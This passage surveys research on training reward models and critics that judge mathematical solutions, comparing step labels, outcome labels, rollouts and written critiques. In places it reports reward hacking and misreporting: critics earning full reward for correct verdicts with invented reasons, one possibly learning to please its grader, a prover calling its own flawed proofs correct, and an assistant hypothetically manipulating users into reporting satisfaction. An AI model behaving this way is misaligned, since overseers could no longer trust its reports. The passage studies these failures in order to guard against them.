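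The comparison between Qwen's rollouts and the model judge is the cleanest, because both were used to label the same solutions. The critic trained on the rollout labels did better on grade-school problems but much worse on the two hardest sets. On the Olympiad set, it passed only 41.3% of correct solutions, against 97.1% for the critic trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if the completers often failed after sound steps. The critic trained on Math-Shepherd's labels had the opposite fault, passing 93.8% of the correct solutions but locating only 7.4% of the errors.

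The human labels came with different solutions, so the labels themselves may not explain all of their advantage. Still, training on them gave the best results on all three harder sets, even though they were the smallest dataset and covered only MATH problems.

The critics rank differently when they are used to choose the best of eight solutions, with the one trained on Qwen's rollouts first and the one trained on human labels third. The differences are small, and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four critics. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test favours critics that predict the final answer, because a critic gets no credit for rejecting a right answer reached by bad reasoning. They found that in ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the critic trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located 3.8% of the errors, while the one trained on human labels located 38.2%. ProcessBench is the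 better guide here for choosing a critic that finds bad reasoning.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better than using the last score for critics trained on human or model judgements, but using the last score worked best for critics trained on rollouts. A rollout score already accounts for possible later errors, so multiplying several of them counts the same risk repeatedly.

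Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with the model judge in a "consensus filter", which kept a solution only if both methods agreed on where the error was. The filter would drop the pen solution, because hard labels point to step 4 and a competent judge would point to step 3. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A critic trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In this test, the filter reduced the training data needed but did not improve on the judge.

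Hard and soft labels performed about the same before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and incorrect steps by giving many correct steps less than the full score. They also tried requiring more than one success before labelling a step correct, and results got worse the more successes they required. Positives with few successes are the least reliable, but many of them are presumably sound steps in hard problems, and labelling those wrong does more damage than leaving some bad steps among the positives. Dropping positives with few successes from the data might avoid both mistakes.

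Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two critics released with the paper, was trained with the filter and hard labels. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for training on human labels and 61.2 for its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, when prompted as a critic. Automatic labels can therefore produce a critic that is better than the model that helped make them. However, the filter can't remove errors that both the judge and the completer miss, and both were Qwen models.

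## Experiments comparing scalar critics trained on coarse and fine labels

The Qwen team's comparison varied the source of the step labels, so it didn't test whether a scalar critic needs step labels. A fair test would train critics from the same base model on the same solutions and change only the labels, but few experiments do this. Some also change how often the critic gives a score. That is a separate variable, because a critic can give a score after every token even if each training solution has only one label.

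### Token scores from outcome labels

Cobbe and colleagues tried this. A GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. One critic gave a single score at the end of a solution, while the other gave a score after every token, with the whole solution's label as the target each time. In the flawed pen solution, the target would be 0 ("wrong") even at 6 × 3 = 18. Training minimised the squared difference between score and target.

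The token-scoring critic learned more slowly but ended up better at picking right answers. It was still improving late in training, when the solution-scoring critic had begun to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that scoring throughout the solution encourages a critic to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. However, dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, brought the solution-scoring critic to a similar level. This suggests that token scores probably helped here mainly by reducing overfitting.

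An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of responses to give the better one a higher score at its last token, and its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. To make those earlier scores more informative, Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two penalties, one for differing from the final score and one for differing from the score at the next token. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of picking the better response using only the first halves from 60.1% to 88.9%. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed (93.5% and 93.6%). When a response listing Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8, the score drops sharply at the 10.

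A version trained on maths solutions with outcome labels scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first error as marked by experts. This was 1.7 points above the best earlier method trained on the same data, but well below good critics trained on step labels.

### Similar accuracy on grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and step labels, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They trained an outcome reward model on 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems. For the process reward model, annotators with a reference solution marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, meaning the first step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake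 counted as right, and the mistake and every step after it counted as wrong, so these are prefix labels.

Each critic then chose among 96 solutions to each test problem. The solver, which had learned by imitating human solutions, was the same throughout.

| Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
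| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The last column gives the share of correct answers with at least one wrong step, from a sample of 200 per method. The two critics differ by about two solutions, far less than the annotators differed among themselves. For the outcome reward model, the share is 0.6% if only errors found by both annotators count, and 8.3% if errors found by either count. The process reward model started from the outcome reward model's weights, so the experiment shows that about 10,000 step labels added little to a large set of outcome labels.

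The paper's large differences in bad reasoning come from how the solver was trained. For a solver trained only on whether its answers were right, 12.4% of right answers had bad reasoning, even when an outcome reward model chose among its solutions. One of its solutions correctly doubles a daily total of 6 face masks but explains that "there are 2 days in a day". Training the solver on the outcome reward model's choices instead reduced the rate to 5.5%.

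That is a surprisingly good result for outcome labels. Across all steps, the outcome reward model's judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Part of this gap could arise because nobody can tell from a sound first step whether the solution will later go wrong. But the pattern was similar at the last step, when no later steps remained. Uesato and colleagues think this happened because recognising a sound step was easier for the critic than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

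### PRM800K and the case for step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. The dataset they released, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 problems.

Annotators knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. They labeled each step positive, negative, or neutral. A positive step is correct and makes progress, while a negative one is incorrect or unreasonable. In the instructions to annotators, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, such as repeating that pens cost £3. But in the paper's main text, the neutral label marks ambiguity, for example a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

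Annotators stopped labelling a solution at the first step they marked negative. In the pen solution, an annotator would presumably stop at step 2, which misquotes the offer. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to make the comparison fairer. Under this rule, both kinds of label show that a flawed solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one.

They also chose which solutions people would read. An obviously wrong solution teaches a critic little, so they picked solutions that the current critic rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. The critic must have misjudged at least one step in each. They repeated this over ten rounds, retraining the critic between rounds. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

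The critic reads a solution once and predicts a label after each step. Its training loss over n labelled steps is the usual cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(human label for step t)

Suppose the critic gives step 1 of the pen solution a 90% chance of being right and step 2 a 60% chance. Step 1 is right, so it adds 0.11 to the sum. Step 2 is wrong, which the critic gave only a 40% chance, so it adds 0.92, and the average is 0.51. Training adjusts the critic mostly in response to step 2, the step it misjudged.

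Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the process reward model picked a right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting however many solutions it had to choose from, and its lead grew with the number. It also led on 234 questions from recent exams that were too new to be in the training text:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
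|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, which are for school students taking university-level courses. It clearly helped only on the harder AMC competition problems.

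These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two critics learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model trained on at least ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process reward model trained on convincing wrong ones. Outcome labels also count a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Separating the verdict from the location

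A second experiment removes most of these problems. Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained much smaller critics, whose base models had about 200 times less pretraining compute. All the small critics were trained on the same solutions, but with one of three kinds of label: step labels up to the first error, a single label per solution that was "correct" only if the large model passed every step, or a single label based on the final answer alone.

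Step labels did best at every amount of data. They beat whole-solution labels from the large critic even though both gave the same verdict on every solution, which shows the value of knowing where the error is. The whole-solution labels beat final-answer labels, which shows the value of not rewarding correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. For this comparison, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% from step labels but does not specify which of the two outcome labels is the baseline.

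This is the best evidence that labels marking where errors occur help a scalar critic choose answers, though the conditions still differed in how scores were computed. The outcome critics' score came from the last token, while the process critics' score combined all the steps. The labels also came from a model, whose judgements may be easier for a small critic to imitate than people's.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a label that only marks the whole solution wrong gives a critic little information. They also see no conflict with Uesato and colleagues' result. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a small number of step-labelled solutions gave about the same performance as a large number of outcome-labelled ones, and step labels outperformed outcome labels as the number of step-labelled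 solutions grew.

In the small experiments, using a critic to choose convincing wrong solutions for labeling made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Retraining that critic brought no further gain and was unstable, for reasons the researchers couldn't find.

Even the large critic missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The critic accepted a step in which the solver counted five favourable outcomes, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either.

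### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between solutions, a process reward model has to reduce its step scores to one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to estimate the chance that every step is right. Taking the minimum judges a solution by its weakest step. Other critics use the last score or the average. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last | Average |
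|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ten steps | 0.95 each | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B, three steps | 0.99, 0.65, 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The product favours B because A has more steps, and each score below 1 lowers the product. The last score favours B because it leaves out the doubtful middle step. Using the last score would be reasonable if the scores were for prefixes, since the last prefix is the whole solution, but then a fall to 0.65 followed by a rise to 0.99 would mean that the solver had repaired the error. The average favours A here, but, like a sum, it can stay high despite a fatal error if many other steps are good.

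The choice between the product and the minimum made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' experiments. The product scored 78.2% and the minimum 77.6% when neutral steps counted as right, and 77.4% and 77.8% when they counted as wrong. These scores differ by at most four problems out of 500. The choice mattered more in the Qwen team's experiments, where the best rule depended on whether the labels described the step's correctness or its chance of leading to a right answer.

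### Larger units and types of error

A single step may be too small a unit for training a critic. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* that many model-written steps add little to the one before. They merge neighbouring steps within a window, collect labels for the merged steps, and then shrink the window, so that the critic trains on both large and small units. They report improvements on two datasets with three losses. Some of the gain may come from the extra training examples that the same solutions yield at each window size, rather than from the larger units.

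Merging steps also makes labels harder to define. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges only two consecutive steps at a time, because a group of four might contain one positive step, two negative and one neutral, and so have no obvious label. Even a pair can be hard to label. If a solver takes £2 off every pen and corrects this in the next line, the pair contains an error but ends with the correct result.

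PathFinder-PRM still labels single steps, but it adds detail to the label by identifying the type of error before scoring the step. This might help a critic that would otherwise overlook one kind of mistake, but naming the types of error did not improve FG-PRM's single critic for all six.

### Finding the bad step without step labels

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia and colleagues train a critic to locate errors using only final-answer labels. They treat a solution as a bag of prefixes. A bag labelled "wrong" contains at least one wrong prefix, and a bag labelled "right" contains none. The critic estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, combines these estimates into one probability for the bag, and learns from the bag's label.

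The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest. This failed, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the label. The critic learned to judge only that one and gave every earlier prefix the same meaningless value. Jia and colleagues use a weighted sum instead:

S = Σ wₜ × pₜ, with wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) ÷ Σ e^(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the error probability for the prefix ending at step t. Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every prefix gets some. If the five prefixes of the pen solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the sum is 0.69 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. A very small α gives nearly the maximum, and a very large one gives nearly the plain average.

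The critic can learn to locate the error because different solutions share prefixes. The step 6 × 3 = 18 occurs in both right and wrong solutions, and training on the right ones lowers the error probability the critic gives it, whereas taking £2 off each pen occurs mostly in wrong solutions. Jia and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the critic with the lowest expected loss labels every prefix correctly. The proof assumes that valid prefixes occur in right solutions at some minimum rate relative to wrong ones. It also assumes that the bag's label is true, which fails when a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

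They compared this method with rollout labels, using solutions from Math-Shepherd. On ProcessBench, their 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 40.2, against 27.8 for the same base model trained on rollout labels. With a smaller base model, the scores were 37.6 and 21.8. The new critic was also slightly better at choosing answers, averaging 55.2% against 53.8%.

These critics did not learn entirely without step labels, since Jia and colleagues chose α by its score on one of the four ProcessBench sets. Another experiment came closer to matching training on step labels. With α at 0.2, a critic trained on whole-solution labels from PRM800K nearly equalled one trained on all its step labels. This experiment has a larger limitation, because the whole-solution labels summarized human step labels, so people still had to read the steps. The result suggests that reliable labels of whether the reasoning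 is correct can replace labels of where the errors are, but it does not show that labels based on the final answer can do so.

### Adding outcome labels to step labels

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines a few step labels with many outcome labels. Its critic, RSP, estimates two probabilities at each step. One is the chance bₜ that the step breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and the other is the chance rₜ that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step t is then

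vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × (1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) × rₜ

Suppose the pen solution is 95% likely to be valid before the solver misreads the discount, and that this step has b = 0.9 and r = 0.05. The probability that the solution is valid then falls to about 10%. If the next step corrects the misreading, with b = 0.05 and r = 0.9, the probability recovers to about 90%. Step labels train v at each labelled step, while outcome labels directly train only the final v. Because the final v depends on all the earlier steps, outcome labels can also adjust the earlier estimates.

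The researchers trained several critics from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The step labels came from a fifth of PRM800K. When the researchers used both step and outcome labels, each training batch had three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. The table shows ProcessBench scores and the accuracy of choosing one solution out of 8 to 128, averaged over six solvers. A single attempt by these solvers is right 64.4% of the time.

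| Critic and labels | ProcessBench | Choosing a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, step labels | 56.6 | 69.1% |
| Ordinary critic, outcome labels | 37.6 | 73.9% |
| Ordinary critic, both | 61.5 | 73.6% |
| Ordinary critic, step labels and its own pseudo-labels | 2.1 | 66.1% |
| RSP, step labels | 58.3 | 72.0% |
| RSP, outcome labels | 56.2 | 74.2% |
| RSP, both | 65.8 | 74.4% |

Outcome labels were enough for choosing solutions. Adding step labels changed almost nothing, and step labels alone did worse. Step labels were far better for training an ordinary critic to locate errors. But an RSP critic trained only on outcome labels scored 56.2, about the same as an ordinary critic trained on step labels, so its design seems to have made up for much of the missing detail in the labels. The outcome labels were unusually clean, though, because another reward model had helped filter the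 solutions to keep high-confidence examples.

Blocking the outcome signal from reaching earlier steps lowered RSP's ProcessBench score by 4 points, so the link between steps helps. But the link is weak: at the median step, a change in the previous step's validity changes the current step's validity by only about 9% as much. Little of the final outcome's signal can therefore travel back more than a step or two through this link.

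The pseudo-labels did very badly. For solutions without step labels, the critic marked a step "right" when it was at least 90% confident that the step was right and "wrong" when it was at least 90% confident of an error, then trained on these labels. It did this from the start of training, when its judgements were still poor. With several of the solvers, the solutions it chose were no better than a single attempt, which suggests that its scores had become nearly constant. Model-made labels can still work, since Lightman and colleagues' small critics learned well from the labels of a large critic that had finished training and did not learn from its own guesses.

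### Adding a reliability to each score

Critics trained on rollout labels have a different problem, because the labels themselves are estimates from a few continuations. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* proposes BetaPRM, which predicts both a chance of success μ and a concentration κ. A higher κ means more confidence in μ. The uncertainty of a step's score is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

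If two steps both have a μ of 0.75, but κ is 3 for the first and 47 for the second, then σ is 0.22 for the first and 0.06 for the second. An ordinary critic would give both steps the same score.

BetaPRM learns κ from the number of successes among 16 continuations. Suppose it predicts μ = 0.5. If κ is 2, the prediction makes every count from 0 to 16 equally likely, so the loss is 2.8 for any count. If κ is very high, the loss is only 1.6 when 8 continuations succeed, but 8.3 when just one does. High confidence therefore lowers the loss only where the critic is usually right. A further penalty discourages high κ when μ differs from the observed share of successes.

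On maths problems with images, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* reports that BetaPRM chose a correct answer from 16 solutions 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than an ordinary critic, depending on the base model. The two critics differ in selection rule as well as training, since BetaPRM also marks down solutions with many uncertain steps. They were about equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones, with BetaPRM scoring between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher. BetaPRM can also stop generating solutions once one is reliably ahead, and otherwise continue from uncertain steps. This method used 17–34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate.

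### How far the results carry

Most of these critics have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests are in mathematics. Size may be less of a concern than the focus on mathematics, because step labels helped both with GPT-4 as the base and with models trained on a tiny fraction of its compute, and RSP outperformed its version without outcome labels at sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But these experiments don't cover the much stronger models of 2026, which may already recognise most of the errors that step labels would teach a smaller critic to find.

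A change in the kind of solution may matter more. One of the six solvers in the RSP experiments was a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, whose traces return to earlier steps more often than the solutions in PRM800K do. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 51.6%. When the ordinary critic trained on step labels chose among its solutions, accuracy fell to 46.0%, while the critic trained on outcome labels raised it to 62.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step labels, reached 61.0%, so step labels in general are not necessarily the cause. But labels that stop at the first error may have contributed, as they may have when the critics that Yang and colleagues observed rejected self-corrected solutions.

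Outside mathematics, outcome labels may teach less about reasoning. Uesato and colleagues point out that bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Step labels could catch this, but only if the labellers understand the task. For example, labelling the steps of a chip design would take someone who knows how to design chips, even though measurements of power use and area are enough to judge the finished layout.

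## Experiments training critics that explain their verdicts

A written critic is harder to train than a scalar critic because it has to explain its verdicts. Developers can check a verdict automatically by comparing it with a label, but they have no equally simple way to check an explanation.

### Copying filtered critiques

One way to start is to have a capable model write many critiques, discard those that fail some test, and fine-tune another model on the rest. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo analyse each step of solutions to school and competition maths problems and mark it right or wrong. If it found an error, it also rewrote the solution from the first wrong step onward.

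The test used only final answers. When a solution's answer was wrong, the researchers kept a critique if it reported an error and the rewrite reached the right answer. When the solution's answer was right, they kept a critique if it reported no errors. Otherwise the model tried again. They trained Llama 3 70B on the critiques they kept, had it repeat the process on its own solutions, and then retrained the original Llama model on both sets of critiques.

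The filter fails when bad reasoning leads to a right answer. If a solver forgets Mira's discount but still reaches £4, the filter would keep a critique that finds nothing wrong and discard one that points out the missing discount. The researchers read a sample of critiques for competition problems and found that 8% of the critiques for right answers had accepted a solution with a faulty step, while 15% of the critiques for wrong answers had misidentified the first error or the reason for it.

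To find out what the written analysis contributed, Zheng and colleagues trained two other critics to give only verdicts. The table shows results on 500 competition problems, where a solution counts as flawed if its final answer is wrong.

| What the critic writes | Verdicts that are right | Flawed solutions rejected | Rejected solutions that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per solution | 63.0% | 39.0% | 84.4% |
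| One verdict per step | 63.8% | 35.9% | 80.2% |
| An analysis and a verdict per step | 72.2% | 73.7% | 66.1% |

Judging each step instead of the whole solution made almost no difference. Writing an analysis doubled the share of flawed solutions the critic rejected, but it also made the critic much stricter. Judging by the figures, it rejected nearly 30% of solutions with right answers, compared with about 9% for the critic that gave only step verdicts. The comparison is also imperfect because each model seems to have judged its own solutions.

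The stricter critic was still useful as a filter. A majority vote among 512 solutions got 65.4% of the problems right. Removing the solutions the critic rejected and then voting among the rest raised this to 68.4%.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

A critic trained by imitation learns only from critiques that another process produced. With reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques and is rewarded when its verdict matches a label. In *CRITIQUE TO VERIFY*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods to train critics that judge whole solutions. They needed imitation first because their base models, from the Qwen2.5-Math family, often just repeated the instructions when asked for a critique.

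In the imitation stage, a small model wrote critiques while seeing a correct solution that it was told not to mention. The researchers kept only the critiques that judged the final answer correctly. In the second stage, the critic no longer saw a correct solution, and its reward depended only on its verdict. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the critic soon learned to call nearly every solution wrong. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

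The critic judged each of 16 solutions 16 times, and solutions it accepted more often got more weight in the vote. The table shows accuracy over five maths tests.

| Size of solver and critic | Majority vote | Critic after imitation | Critic after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.7% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 61.8% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

Imitation alone barely changed the results, so most of the small gain came from reinforcement learning. The system can also decline to answer when the critic accepts few of the solutions behind the winning answer. This was scored with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller system's score from 20.5 to 32.7 (out of 100), but the larger system's only from 30.2 to 31.3.

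A reward for one final verdict can also affect judgements of earlier steps. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model as both solver and critic. After each step, it writes a short critique and a score of 1 or 0. The model first learned this format from about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for its critiques only if the last score correctly indicated whether the final answer was right.

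Without this reward, the model accepted 93.9% of its correct steps and caught 31.6% of its wrong ones. With it, the model accepted 85.1% and caught 57.3%, and the harmonic mean rose from 46.4 to 67.4. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels for the test. On one of the five problem sets, Claude Opus 4.7 labeled about half as many steps incorrect as GPT-5-mini did, but the critic's harmonic mean there hardly changed.

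Much of the improvement probably comes from the critic flagging more steps, 23% instead of 11%. A critic that flags more steps can catch more errors without getting any better at telling right steps from wrong ones. The signal detection measure d′, which separates this ability from the tendency to flag steps, rises only from about 1.07 to 1.22 on the averaged figures. The critic still missed more than half of the wrong final answers, and in one trace it accepted a conversion of 3 megaparsecs into 3,000 parsecs, which is too small by a factor of 1,000.

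In 2025, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues introduced StepWiser, which also writes out its reasoning about single steps but is a separate model from the solver. They trained it with reinforcement learning on rollout labels, so each step has its own training signal. They report that it judges steps more accurately than existing methods.

### The right verdict for an invented reason

None of these rewards depends on the critic's explanation. Suppose a critic reads the pen solution and writes, "Step 1 is wrong because 6 × 3 is 16, so the solution is wrong." The reason is false, but the verdict is right, so the critic gets the full reward, and training makes critiques like this one more likely. With only two possible verdicts, a critic can be right half the time by guessing.

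Filtering by verdict has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues had people check 30 critiques from each of two training sets, and the checkers judged 24 accurate in one set and 23 in the other. Even the paper's showcase critique contains an error. The problem is to find the fewest games 16 teams must play so that among any three teams, two have met. The solution's answer is 65, which the critique correctly replaces with 120 − 64 = 56. But its first point misstates the task as requiring that the complement graph, which links teams that have not met, contain no three unlinked teams. Three such teams would all have played each other, which the problem allows.

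Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often critics that compare two responses choose the better one but give a flawed critique. This happened in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter critic trained with rewards for its choices. The researchers compared each critique with a person's, so a critique could be flawed because it made a false claim or because it raised a trivial complaint and missed the main fault.

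### Scoring the critique as well as the verdict

The developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 tried to remove the reward for invented errors. Their critic reads a whole proof, writes an analysis and predicts a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample. The first version of the critic earned

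score reward = 1 − |predicted score − true score|

as long as its output followed the required format. If the true score is 0, a prediction of 0 earns 1, a prediction of 0.5 earns 0.5 and a prediction of 1 earns nothing. (A critic that always predicted 0.5 would never earn less than 0.5.) The analysis itself didn't affect the reward.

The researchers then added meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a set of the critic's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the errors it reports are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes them inaccurately or its score doesn't fit them. The new reward is the product

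score reward × meta-verification score

Suppose the true score of the pen solution is 0 because of the misread discount in step 3. Five possible critiques would then earn the following rewards:

| Critique | Predicted score | Score reward | Meta-verification score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the misread discount | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds it, but also claims that 6 × 3 is not 18 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
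| Claims only that 6 × 3 is not 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds only the misquoted rule in step 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first reward, the third critique would have earned as much as the first.

As the last row shows, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that finds no errors, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Missed errors lower the critic's reward only when they make its predicted score wrong. For a proof with three fatal errors, finding one is enough for the full reward. This suits a critic whose job is to reject bad proofs, but it does little to reward the complete list of errors that someone repairing the proof would want.

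With meta-verification in the reward, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its scoring accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that in this case better reasons did not lead to better verdicts. The meta-verifier that graded the analyses had also supplied part of the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular grader scores highly. It could also have raised its average by reporting fewer doubtful errors. New expert grades would show how much the analyses really improved.

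### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues therefore used the critic to label new proofs in four stages:

1. The critic analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an error several times, and a majority of these checks must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
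4. If no analysis finds a genuine error, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

Repetition helps because a critic that usually misses an error may still find it occasionally. If each of 16 independent analyses has a 20% chance of catching a subtle error, the chance that at least two catch it is about 86%. The procedure also relies on errors being easier to check once reported than to find, which seems plausible for most mathematical errors.

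In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure. The main risk is an error that the critic never notices, however many analyses it runs. Every analysis would then pass the proof, the proof would be labelled 1, and the next version of the critic would learn to accept the same error.

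### Training a prover to assess its own proofs

The critic also supplied the reward for training a proof generator. When the researchers asked an early generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × M

P is the critic's score for the proof, A is the score reward for the generator's prediction of P, and M is the meta-verification score for its self-assessment. The reward favors accurate self-assessment but gives more weight to the quality of the proof. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. If the proof is worthless, the generator gets 0.24 for explaining what is wrong with it and nothing for calling it perfect. If the proof has a minor error, the generator gets 0.62 for reporting the error and 0.50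 for overlooking it.

For each of the hardest competition problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and used the analyses to write improved versions for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its proofs.

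These results are strong evidence that the complete system worked. They are weaker evidence that meta-verification helped, because Shao and colleagues did not train a generator without it for comparison, and the large search must account for some of the success.

### Comparing critiques with experts' notes

For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues compared two kinds of reward for training a critic. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and used about 2,000 proofs in which experts had marked fatal and minor errors. One version earned a reward only for the right verdict. For another, the reward also depended on the critic's reasons. gpt-oss-120b compared the critique with the expert's notes and gave partial credit on the scale used in VerifierBench.

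The notes give the grader an easier job than DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has to work out for itself whether a reported error is real. But this scale only narrows the loophole, because a critic that rejects a flawed proof for an invented reason still receives 0.5, compared with 0 under DeepSeek's rules.

The researchers then added three more components, one on top of another:

| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
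|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With harder examples | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight passes per proof | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons raised the true negative rate from 67.3% to 72.1% and left the true positive rate almost unchanged. The result is encouraging, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. The table covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons improved.

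The training data had a larger effect. The harder examples were mostly flawed proofs, which made the critic too ready to reject proofs. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repairs that strong models judged correct. Adding these raised the true positive rate by 24.6 points and lowered performance on flawed proofs by only 2.8 points. Repaired proofs may be especially useful because they resemble the flawed originals, so the critic has to detect the change that made the argument valid.

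In the last version, the critic reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if all eight readings accept it. If the readings made independent mistakes, a critic that accepts a valid proof 81.4% of the time would accept it all eight times only 19% of the time. In fact, 79.4% of valid proofs passed all eight readings, so the readings must agree on most valid proofs. They also agree on many of their mistakes, since 15% of the flawed proofs passed all eight readings.

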